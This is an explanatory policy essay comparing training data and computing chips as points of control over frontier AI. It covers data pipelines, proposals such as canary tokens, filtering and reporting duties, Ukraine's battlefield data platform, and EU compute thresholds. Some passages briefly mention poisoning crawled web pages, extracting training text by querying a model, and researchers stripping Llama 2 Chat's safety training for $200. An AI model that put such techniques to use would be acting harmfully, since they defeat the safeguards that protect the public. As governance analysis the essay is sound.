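# Training Data as a Chokepoint for Governing Frontier AI

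## What a chokepoint is and how data enters a frontier model

Training data is the text, computer code, images and other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. The other two technical inputs to a model are algorithms, the procedures by which it learns, and the computing power, or compute, used to run them. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of companies develop them.

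Governments already use compute to influence who can build frontier models, chiefly by restricting exports of advanced chips. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposed that governments treat data as a second means of control. Other writers hold that the people and firms who produce data should own it, so that they can charge for its use or refuse it. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about whether control over training data could slow frontier AI down or change what the models can do, and whether it would work as well as control over chips.

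A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain through which an activity must pass and where one party can observe, limit or stop it. The Bosphorus is a literal example. Seagoing ships have no other way out of the Black Sea, and Turkey, which holds both shores, can count the ships that pass and, under some conditions, turn warships back.

Five tests help decide whether an input to AI is a chokepoint. The input must be essential, meaning that nobody can build a frontier model without it or with a substitute. An outsider must be able to detect its use. Whoever controls it must be able to deny access. Its quantity must be measurable, because enforcing a limit requires knowing when a developer has crossed it. And it must have few suppliers, since a buyer refused by one could otherwise go to another.

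The tests come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to explain why chips are a promising place to intervene. It rates data low on detectability and supply concentration and medium on excludability and quantifiability, while compute scores high on all four. These ratings are the paper's own judgements, not measurements, and they treat all data as one thing, even though a public web page and a pharmaceutical company's unpublished assay results would score differently.

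### Non-rival and excludable goods

Two terms from economics help explain why data is hard to control. A good is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others. A recipe is non-rival because any number of cooks can follow it at once. A good is excludable if people can in practice be prevented from using it, as a cinema keeps out anyone without a ticket. The two properties vary independently. A secret recipe is both non-rival and excludable, but once someone publishes it, it is no longer excludable.

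Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of a dataset leaves no less of it for others. The chip company NVIDIA publishes large cleaned datasets under the name Nemotron. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with strong Korean-language training, about 70 percent of that model's pretraining text came from these datasets. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used many of the same files for the models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Developers cannot share a chip in this way, because a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another.

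*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes open government data as non-excludable, a company's internal records as excludable, and AI training corpora as "variable". Excludability usually depends on whether the data has been published. As Sastry and colleagues point out, an owner can keep data private before releasing it, but afterwards anyone who has downloaded a copy can pass it on at almost no cost, even if the original disappears from its website. Hausenloy and colleagues add that data needs no conspicuous infrastructure. A developer can move a dataset on a hard drive or over an encrypted connection, which counts against data on the detection test. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) treats excludability as a precondition for a market, so law or technology has to provide it when data is not naturally excludable.

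### The stages at which data enters a model

Data enters a model at several points, and a rule that works at one may have no effect at another. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about the data they use at any of these points. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that developers typically disclose basic facts, such as the size of the corpus or its main sources, and keep the detailed composition private. The figures below therefore come mostly from models whose developers release more. These models are somewhat behind the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its model trailed the best closed models by three to six months.

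Developers collect most of their raw text from the public web. They run crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and copy them, or use the free archive from the non-profit Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a two-week crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, roughly 400 terabytes uncompressed. About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive. Developers also license material from companies such as Shutterstock and Getty Images, and commission new material from specialised vendors such as Scale AI.

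Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites and sells them tools against unwanted bots, published crawler figures in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). In June 2026, training accounted for 52 percent of requests from crawlers whose purpose it could identify, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. Crawlers that combine training with search or other uses made up more than 36 percent. A site cannot tell from the request alone how one of these crawlers will use its content.

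Developers clean raw web pages, which are full of menus, spam, duplicates and private details. The K2 Team's pipeline identified the language of each page, discarded unwanted web addresses and poor lines of text, removed personally identifiable information, and kept one copy of each duplicate. This left 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion web documents, which the team ran through three automatic quality classifiers. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word.) Only about a seventh of those tokens were placed in the highest of five quality tiers. DeepSeek removed batches of machine-generated and templated pages, because training on too much of other models' output can make a model worse.

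Developers can also remove particular content during cleaning. To keep its models from simply memorising the answers to published tests, the K2 Team searched its data for the test questions and deleted 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. Matches made up at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any of them. The search matched overlapping runs of words, so, as the team acknowledges, it would miss paraphrased or translated questions.

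**Pretraining.** In the first and broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in this corpus from the tokens before it. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the compute. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two V4 models and 33 trillion for the larger. The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion for its largest model and about 22 trillion for four smaller ones. As English prose, 33 trillion tokens would fill about 250 million books of 100,000 words each, though pretraining data isn't all prose, or even all text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a run on about 15 trillion tokens that mixed text with images.

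Corpus sizes are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own way of splitting text into tokens. Motif 3's corpus is 12.5 trillion tokens by its developer's count but more than 15 trillion by the methods used for the other models in the comparison. The size of a corpus also doesn't show how much of it people wrote. The K2 Team's pretraining data includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, meaning data that a model or program produced. Outsiders depend on developers for such facts. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of pretraining disclosure across 41 model releases, had to work from the documents that developers chose to publish.

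Many developers now add a shorter stage between this one and the next, called mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it, including long documents, code, and records of models carrying out tasks with software tools.

In post-training, the developer turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and completes tasks, partly by showing the model examples. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens of these for its largest model, about 2 percent of the pretraining volume. The model also practices by attempting tasks. A program or a second model scores each result, and training reinforces whatever scored well. For office work, such as building documents and spreadsheets, the K2 Team needed 5,600 practice tasks. The numbers are small because the model's own attempts make up most of the text it learns from. The developer has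 to obtain good tasks and a reliable way of scoring them.

Post-training also uses distillation heavily, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained its own specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used all of them as teachers for a single model. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* mentions a recurring suspicion that DeepSeek also distils from American competitors' models, and notes that DeepSeek neither confirms this nor names specific datasets in its report.

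A model can still take in new data after training, through retrieval. It sends a query to a search engine, reads the results and answers from them, without any change to what it learned in training. Each question brings in only a small amount of data. When the K2 Team trained its model to search, each query returned five documents by default and ten at most, and the model could then request the full text of any of them. Across many users, the traffic is considerable. Cloudflare found that crawling on behalf of a user who had just asked a question grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Withholding a document from training therefore does not keep it from a model's users if the document stays on the open web.

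### Slowing AI and shaping it

People who talk about "governing data" may want to slow the growth of general capability, or they may want to shape which capabilities a model has, for instance by leaving it good at medicine but poor at designing pathogens. Sastry and colleagues make this distinction for compute, separating changes in the overall pace of AI progress from efforts to advance beneficial uses ahead of harmful ones. Hausenloy and colleagues want data governance to serve both aims.

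Slowing a developer and shaping what its models learn call for different measures. The argument for slowing rests on volume, because developers need more data roughly in proportion to the compute they use, and beyond some point extra compute without fresh data brings diminishing returns. To slow a developer this way, a government would have to put a large share of trillions of tokens out of reach, deal with whatever the developer could use instead, and do the same to its competitors. Shaping can target much less data. The documents that teach a dangerous skill may be a minute fraction of the corpus, and a developer could perhaps drop them with little loss to the model's other abilities, but it would have to find them, including paraphrases and translations. A developer can also shape a model by giving extra weight to material it wants the model to learn from.

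The distinction affects how well data meets the five tests. Ordinary web text comes from tens of millions of hosts, and no single host has any power over a frontier developer. Some specialised datasets are each held by a single laboratory or company, which can refuse access to them.

The aims overlap in practice. A rule that removed all biology papers would shape a model and probably also make it weaker in general. But changing the mix of data need not change overall performance much. Before its main training runs, the K2 Team compared three mixtures, with web text making up 23 to 37 percent of each. It predicted that a model with about 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, would average between 55.1 and 57.4 across 13 tests, depending on the mixture. These scores are extrapolated from much smaller models, and the mixtures differed only in proportions, not in which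 subjects they included. An average like this is a reasonable gauge of slowing, but it could stay level while a model lost one skill entirely.

### The data levers

A data lever is any rule or practice that controls AI development by controlling the data it uses. Seven recur in the debate.

- Exclusive rights, such as copyright or the EU's database right, let an owner forbid copying or charge for it.
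- Blocking by data holders means that a website or archive refuses crawlers, puts its material behind a login, or sells access by contract.
- Disclosure duties oblige developers to tell a regulator, an auditor or the public what they trained on; Hausenloy and colleagues would apply them only to developers above a set threshold.
- Privacy orders are decisions by which a court or regulator, under a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, makes a company stop using personal data or delete it.
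- Filtering duties require developers to remove specified material before training, for example to criteria that a government safety agency writes and auditors check.
- Limits on transfer or sale restrict who may receive a dataset, through licences, export rules, or a requirement that data vendors verify their customers' identity.
- Limits on distillation, in a provider's terms of service or in law, forbid others to train models on the outputs of its model.

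## The case for governing frontier AI through its data

Hausenloy and colleagues make the fullest argument for using data to govern frontier models. They worry mainly about catastrophic harm, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and they treat disputes over copyright, privacy and bias as early trials of data controls. They propose these controls to complement chip controls and evaluations. Chip controls limit how much computing a developer can do but not what the model learns, and outsiders cannot reliably monitor what a data centre does once it is running. Evaluations test a finished model for dangerous abilities, so they can detect an ability only after it exists, and they can miss it.

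### The premises

Every current model depends on its training data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model with trillions of parameters that was trained only on Shakespeare and might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

Hausenloy and colleagues go further and tie particular skills to particular data. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can fine-tune a general model on a specialised dataset. Keeping such data out of training would stop a model from learning the skill, before anyone had used compute on it. The link between skills and particular data is the premise most open to doubt. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may not trace back to specific training examples, and if a model can work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry textbooks, deleting the explicit recipe achieves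 little. Experiments that filter hazardous material out of a corpus can test this premise directly.

The argument for slowing AI rests on the claim that data needs grow roughly in line with compute. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the 2022 scaling study by Hoffmann and colleagues for this claim, but the study supports only a weaker version. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, the best model size and the best dataset size grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute. A developer with a hundred times the compute therefore needs about ten times the data. Data still limits growth under this rule, but much later than a linear rule would imply.

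The remaining premise is that good data is scarce. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could exhaust suitable public text between 2026 and 2032. Repeatedly training on the same text risks overfitting, where the model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Whoever held the remaining good data could then set conditions on its use.

### The supply chain

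Hausenloy and colleagues trace data through a chain of actors. The producers are people who post online, journalists, researchers and businesses. Aggregators such as Common Crawl and the large technology companies gather the data, and processors clean and structure it. Developers train models on it. Vendors sell developers licensed collections or material that paid workers have labelled, and evaluators use other datasets to test the models.

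One company can fill several of these positions. The paper lists Google as an aggregator, a processor and a developer. A rule about data sales doesn't apply when a firm collects, cleans and uses its own data. The number of actors also falls along the chain, from millions of producers to a few frontier developers, which makes developers the easiest to regulate.

### The five proposals

The paper surveys ten measures that others have tried or discussed, including licences and background checks for dangerous datasets, and recommends five that it describes as underexplored.

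A canary token is a unique string that an author plants in a document so that anyone who finds a copy can trace its source. Security teams already use such strings to detect intruders. Under the proposal, a laboratory that publishes something hazardous would embed a token and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers which tokens to look for, and developers would have to remove any document containing one from their training data. Searching for an exact string takes little compute and requires no judgement about content. If a finished model could reproduce a document's token, that would also be good evidence that the developer had trained on that document. But the scheme protects only marked documents, and it fails if someone reposts the text without the token or if a dishonest developer deletes the token and keeps the document.

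Mandatory filtering would require developers, and whoever processes data for them, to apply the government's criteria with automated classifiers, and auditors would check the results. Developers already filter for quality, so the tools exist. Hausenloy and colleagues favour language models over fixed rules because a language model can weigh context, whereas a list of banned words might discard a public-health page along with a weapon recipe. Reading trillions of tokens this way is expensive, so they suggest using smaller specialised classifiers. Filtering would also catch some poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text on web pages that crawlers are likely to visit. A developer could comply loosely by setting the classifier to remove only the most blatant cases, or could show auditors a filtered corpus and train on a different one.

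Auditors could catch that kind of substitution only if they knew which data had gone into which model, and they would learn some of this through the reporting duty. Above a threshold, developers and vendors would send a government auditor the size, sources and composition of their pretraining and post-training datasets, their filtering methods and any significant changes. The government would learn whether a company had acquired its data lawfully and how fast each company was scaling up. A violator could leave a dataset out of its report. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that such omissions might be caught with proof of training data, an emerging set of methods for verifying which datasets a developer used to train a model. They concede that governments would have to build the expertise to evaluate the reports.

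The fourth proposal would require developers, aggregators and vendors to protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, from theft as carefully as developers protect a model's trained parameters, or weights. They would have to use encryption, access controls, secure computing environments and regular audits. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a thief with the pretraining corpus could recreate a model of similar performance, although the thief would also need the compute. They acknowledge that these measures leave a gap, because attackers can extract training text by querying a finished model from outside, and there is no well-established defence against this. Better security also would not stop a developer who holds the data lawfully from misusing it.

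Data vendors would have to verify who their customers are for large or sensitive sales, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. They would also keep records and disclose the buyers of certain datasets to the government. A buyer could evade the checks by splitting an order to stay under the threshold, using a front company, or going to a vendor in a country without the rule. The checks would matter most for an unknown group that wants a specialised dataset. They would matter less for frontier developers, which are already easy to identify and can collect much of their data without a vendor.

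Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce these measures in stages. Canary tokens would come first, to show how much unauthorised use occurs. Reporting and customer checks would follow, and governments would mandate filtering and security only if the earlier steps proved insufficient. The first two stages would therefore do more to gather information than to restrict data use.

The paper argues that controlling access to data could prevent rapid, uncontrolled scaling, but none of the five measures caps how much data a developer may use. A lawful developer could comply with all five and still train on as much text as it could find. Slowing AI this way would require a body that can refuse developers access to data in bulk. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) had proposed such a body, though for a different purpose.

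The public data trust that Chan and colleagues propose would be a national institution in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. It would scrape the web, collect the human ratings used in post-training, and license both to commercial developers in return for a share of their revenue. It could also attach conditions, such as audits. Chan and colleagues observe that a trust controlling everyone's work would have a great deal of bargaining power, which a single writer who withholds work lacks. The plan depends on developers giving up their own scraping, which they can continue at little expense, so the trust would need ways to verify what they trained on and legal or commercial ways to bring them in. Chan and colleagues expect the trust to require considerable political will and acknowledge that model-generated data could make human data less central.

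### What the authors concede

Hausenloy and colleagues treat synthetic data as a serious threat to their scheme. A model that never learned a dangerous skill should be unable to write training data that teaches it. But developers usually add safety restrictions after pretraining, so the unreleased version of a model may still produce dangerous text, and a developer outside the rules could generate such text and pass it on. Regulators can track data when it moves from one party to another in the supply chain, but there is no transfer to track when a developer generates its own data in private. In 2024 they judged that synthetic data was not yet a viable replacement for human data. Developers now use it on a much larger scale, as in the K2 Team's pretraining data.

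They also expect data governance to become harder if models learn more from less data, because a developer could then assemble a sufficient dataset in secret. They leave the contested definition of harmful content to public oversight and do not propose a universal one. A developer might want to remove racist text, for example, but a model may need to have seen some to recognise racism. For developers beyond the reach of any one government, they propose international coordination, which chip controls also need.

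### The critique of model thresholds

Gupta and colleagues make a different argument for focusing on data, starting with a criticism of rules that single out models by size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its main threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. By the estimates they collected, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, among the most capable models of the time, fell below the American threshold but above the European one.

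There are two further arguments that size is a poor guide to risk. The first is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In under a year, the best comparable image classifiers rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent accuracy on a standard test while the operations they needed fell by 42 percent. This is only indirect evidence, because the 42 percent fall is in the operations needed to process one image, whereas the legal thresholds count the total for a training run. The second is that a small model with the right data can beat a large one at a particular task. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters that outlines objects in pictures, scored 81.7 on a standard test of how closely its outlines match the correct ones, while PaliGemma, a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4.

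The comparison shows that a compute threshold can miss a specialised model. A modest system trained on pathogen data, for example, could be dangerous and still fall far below any threshold in use. Outlining objects is a narrow skill, though, so the comparison doesn't show that small models can match frontier models in general.

Gupta and colleagues want regulators to judge a model together with its data, including what it reads after training. They distinguish retrieval, in which a model returns something its data contained, from derivation, in which it combines separate facts into something none of its sources stated. For example, a model might read introductory physics and chemistry textbooks and work out how to build a toy rocket. Existing laws on personal identifiers, classified documents and child sexual abuse material already cover much of what a model could retrieve. Derivation is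 harder to govern through data because the danger doesn't come from any single document. As models get better at derivation, developers can achieve less by removing particular texts. Gupta and colleagues say nobody yet knows how far this ability extends.

Their remedy is a new kind of evaluation, which was still in development when they wrote. For each task, evaluators would plot a model's fluency, meaning its command of the form of an answer, against its correctness. The paper's hypothesis is that a model first gains mostly from being bigger and later mostly from better data. If so, a developer could use the plot to see whether shrinking the model or pruning its dataset would remove a dangerous ability. They accept that their analysis would need revisiting if researchers learned to condense large datasets into very few examples, or if models came to reason without memorising any data.

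### Stocks and flows

In 2026 the discussion turned to countries that hold valuable data and want something in exchange for it. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, an essay by guywj, addresses middle powers, which lack the money and chips to build frontier models. It distinguishes stocks of data from flows. A stock is a fixed collection, such as an archive of genomes. Once a developer has trained on it, the model's weights keep what it learned, and the holder, unable to take that back, loses its bargaining power. A flow keeps renewing itself, so users have to return for more. Factory sensors produce a constant flow of readings, but thousands of firms hold them and none can set terms for the rest. The strongest position is therefore a flow that one institution controls access to.

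The stage when data enters the model matters for the same reason. guywj rates pretraining as the worst stage to trade data, because a single training run absorbs it permanently. Retrieval is much better for the data holder, since the model must query the database each time and the holder can cut off access. This leverage serves a different purpose from the governance proposals of 2024. A country that trades data for access to frontier models does not want to slow them, and its data may improve them.

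Ukraine comes closest to the ideal. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone software on the country's battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes the platform, Avengers Labs, as an annotated set of 5 million frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry and drones (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). Most of the frames come from DELTA, the military's battle-management system, which continually adds more. To get access, companies apply, pass checks for Russian ties and sanctions, and sign a licence.

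Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, explain the reasoning behind Ukraine's terms for sharing footage. Partners may train models on it but may not take it away, so Ukraine avoids a one-time sale. A single centre in the ministry manages access and can change or withdraw it. Partners who leave also lose the new footage that would keep their models current.

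Later reports confirm much of this design. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), Britain signed an agreement on 24 August that made it the platform's first foreign partner, and in exchange offered Ukraine help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that British firms work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, and that Ukraine anonymises the footage and delays its release to protect soldiers. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reports that up to 12 British companies will join more than 30 Ukrainian ones already on the platform. Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026)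 reports that Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. guywj describes the partners as American, which these reports do not support.

This leverage has limits. The Ukrainian ministry's announcement does not specify whether a company may keep a model it trains on the platform, and refers applicants to a cabinet resolution for the full terms. A company that could keep its model would benefit from it until the footage went out of date. It is uncertain how quickly that happens; guywj asserts that a model trained on 2023 footage is materially less useful against the electronic warfare of 2025, but gives no measurements. The release delay also means that partners get somewhat older data. Livingstone notes that Ukraine had already shared combat-derived training data with allies, so part of the stock is outside its control.

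Steckler and Winter-Levy add that the United States and Israel have combat data of their own, that synthetic data is improving, and that Ukraine cannot credibly threaten to cut off partners on whom it depends. Ukraine's supply of new data would also shrink if the war ended. This data is not a chokepoint for frontier models, whose developers have managed without it. It is used to train specialised software for recognising targets, although they argue that the language models armies use to set targeting priorities lack combat data too.

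guywj doubts that the new records patients generate every day would give Britain's National Health Service (NHS) much leverage over an AI developer. The records cover a large population, and the United States has no single health service that could produce an equivalent. But a developer might get so much medical value from one bulk training run that losing later updates would not matter for years. The NHS would keep its leverage only if training took place on NHS computers and the deal required continued access. This assumes the records are properly centralised, and guywj leaves open whether that is politically achievable.

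The Protein Data Bank has the opposite problem. This public archive of protein structures made it possible to build AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape. It is clearly essential, because scientists around the world built it up over decades and a developer could not quickly commission a replacement. But it is not excludable, because anyone can download it. guywj argues that this openness is part of what made the archive valuable, since researchers would be reluctant to contribute and label their results for an archive that one country could close.

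## The case for governing chips instead of data

Hausenloy and colleagues propose data controls as a complement to chip controls, while Sastry and colleagues think chips are the better place to start. Both groups want governments to act before a model exists, because a finished model is hard to contain. It is a file, and anyone who obtains it, legally or by theft, can run a copy on so few chips that a regulator is unlikely to notice. A single use can also do damage far away, for example if someone designs a pathogen with a model's help and circulates the design. Regulators could instead monitor the inputs to a model, and Sastry and colleagues find chips much easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people.

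Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. The group agrees that compute matters but disagrees about which of the measures in the paper, if any, would be desirable. The computation that developers used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on larger clusters of chips. Models improved predictably as a result, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

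Scaling laws cover data as well as compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that favours compute rules, concedes that a shortage of good data could hold back scaling. Because both matter to scaling, the case for governing chips instead of data depends on how much easier chips are to control.

### Detecting, denying and counting chips

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips working together, and a cluster that size is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, about as much as tens of thousands of American households use. The building that holds such a cluster can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a large power connection. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres had more than 100 megawatts of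 capacity in 2023.

A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing, and most large data centres run ordinary business software. A regulator would need the operator to report a training run in order to identify it. An owner could also build a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

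Denying access to chips is simpler than denying access to data. Whoever holds a chip decides who uses it. Developers either own their chips or, more commonly, rent time on them from a cloud provider that can cut off their access. Even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the owner notices. Information is much harder to take back. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Copyright, contracts and criminal law can restrict copying, but Sastry and colleagues consider them far from perfectly effective, especially across borders.

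Chips are also easy to count. Manufacturers publish each chip's speed, memory and data exchange rate, so an inspector can work out what a cluster could train. Data has no equally good unit, since token counts depend on how the text is split, and a trillion tokens of spam is much less useful to a developer than a trillion tokens of textbooks.

### The chip supply chain

The fourth property is concentration. A few firms dominate each of several steps between a silicon wafer and a training run.

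The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90 percent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and newer, and Samsung held the rest. The American company NVIDIA, which designs AI chips but does not make them, had more than 90 percent of the market for data centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate chip rental. These figures date from 2020 to 2023, and the shares may have changed since.

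If one of these firms refuses to sell to a buyer, the buyer has few alternatives, and new suppliers take a long time to appear. Extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Manufacturers might be able to produce advanced chips without them, but much less efficiently.

Developers are the only small group in the data supply chain, so a data rule has to target them, though they have the strongest motive to evade it. A chip rule can target a supplier several steps earlier. It can also leave most computing unaffected, since by the paper's estimate AI chips for data centres made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

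### A corpus and a cluster compared

A single training run shows how differently the two inputs behave. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about as much as the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for the computation:

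operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 reflects how training works. To predict a token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For this run:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, can perform at most 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or roughly 6,000 chips working for a month. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs almost 8 megawatts before cooling and networking. At the cloud price that Sastry and colleagues assumed, $5.60 per chip-hour, the run costs about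 $25 million.

At 4 bytes a token, the text takes up about 60 terabytes and fits on three large hard drives.

The gap between computation and data size widens with scale. If the developer increased both parameters and tokens tenfold, training would take a hundred times as much computation, equivalent to 600,000 of the same chips running for a month, while the text would fit on about thirty drives.

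These numbers are approximate. Newer chips do more work per second, so a developer would need fewer of them. The formula also assumes that a model uses all its parameters to process each token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. Neither adjustment would shrink a cluster to near the size of a few hard drives.

Data is easier than chips to hide, move and copy once someone has it, but that doesn't make it easy to obtain. A hospital archive that has never left the hospital's own computers is as hard for an outsider to get as a chip. But one leak is enough to end the hospital's control, because whoever gets the archive can copy it, while someone who steals a chip has only that chip.

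### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group the uses of compute governance under three headings. One is visibility, which means knowing who is building advanced AI and at what scale. Satellite images and company announcements give a rough picture. Governments could learn more by requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of large customers and report very large computing jobs. They could also keep a registry in which sellers record every transfer of an AI chip, so that auditors could trace missing chips.

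A cluster's behavior also gives clues about whether it is training a model. A cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that is training a model mostly reads from local storage. Chips might eventually keep tamper-resistant logs that developers could show to inspectors without exposing trade secrets. Inspectors still could not learn from a count of operations what text the chips had processed, so these measures could not replace the dataset reports that Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

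Allocation means changing who gets compute and when. Governments already do this when they subsidise computing time for academic researchers or block exports of advanced chips to rival countries. They could also direct compute towards defensive work, such as cybersecurity, so that defences are ready before dangerous AI abilities become widespread.

The most ambitious version of chip governance is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading AI chips and release them at a pace they chose. In the paper's illustration, if the reserve's managers worried that AI was progressing too fast, they might fill half of each recent order and hold the other half for at least six months. This would slow AI directly, which none of Hausenloy and colleagues' five data measures would do. It would also be expensive, probably raise chip prices, and give great power to whoever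 ran it. The reserve could not reverse progress, because developers would keep the chips they already had.

The simplest enforcement proposal is to require cloud providers to refuse a very large job until the developer has submitted audit results. Other proposals would change the chips themselves. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips communicate outside a small group, which would make them hard to combine into a large cluster. Chips could also carry a digital licence that a regulator renews, and stop working when it expires. For the riskiest training runs, several parties might have to give approval before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person.

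Sastry and colleagues describe these hardware mechanisms as highly speculative. They warn that attackers could use a remote off switch to shut down the computers it was meant to control.

### How a training threshold works

A government can also use the amount of computation spent on training as a sign of which models need scrutiny, without controlling any chips. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, meaning risk of serious and widespread harm. Its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft or tampering.

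The model in the worked example, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, falls below the threshold. It would cross at about 111 billion parameters if trained on the same text, or at about 24 trillion tokens if its parameter count stayed the same. The European Commission cites this as an advantage of compute. Because compute rises with both model size and the amount of data, the law does not need a separate limit for each.

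Developers reserve their chips in advance, so they can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and the Commission expects them to do so to within 30 percent. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider and exclude planned safety measures as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be equally capable or influential.

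The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The rules for counting computation must also cover synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the computation behind publicly available synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. It also does not have to count the original training of a model it uses as a teacher in distillation. A developer can therefore benefit from a much larger training run without counting the computation behind it.

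Models that cross the threshold are still allowed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds this way, to select models for closer examination, since computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Computation is still a convenient filter because developers can calculate it in advance, regulators can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

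### Limits that advocates admit

Advocates of compute governance share Gupta and colleagues' worry about small specialised models. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 used fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

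President Biden's executive order tried to allow for this by setting a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. To apply it, a regulator would have had to know what data the developer used. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even this lower threshold.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run at little cost. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that many such techniques help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Users can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and they can undo its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. Controls on large clusters would not affect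 any of these methods.

Fixed compute thresholds also become less useful as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as scaling continues to improve performance. Their developers would remain few and visible, and governments would see new abilities at the frontier before they spread. The argument would weaken if developers learned to split one training run across many small sites, because they would then have less need for large data centres.

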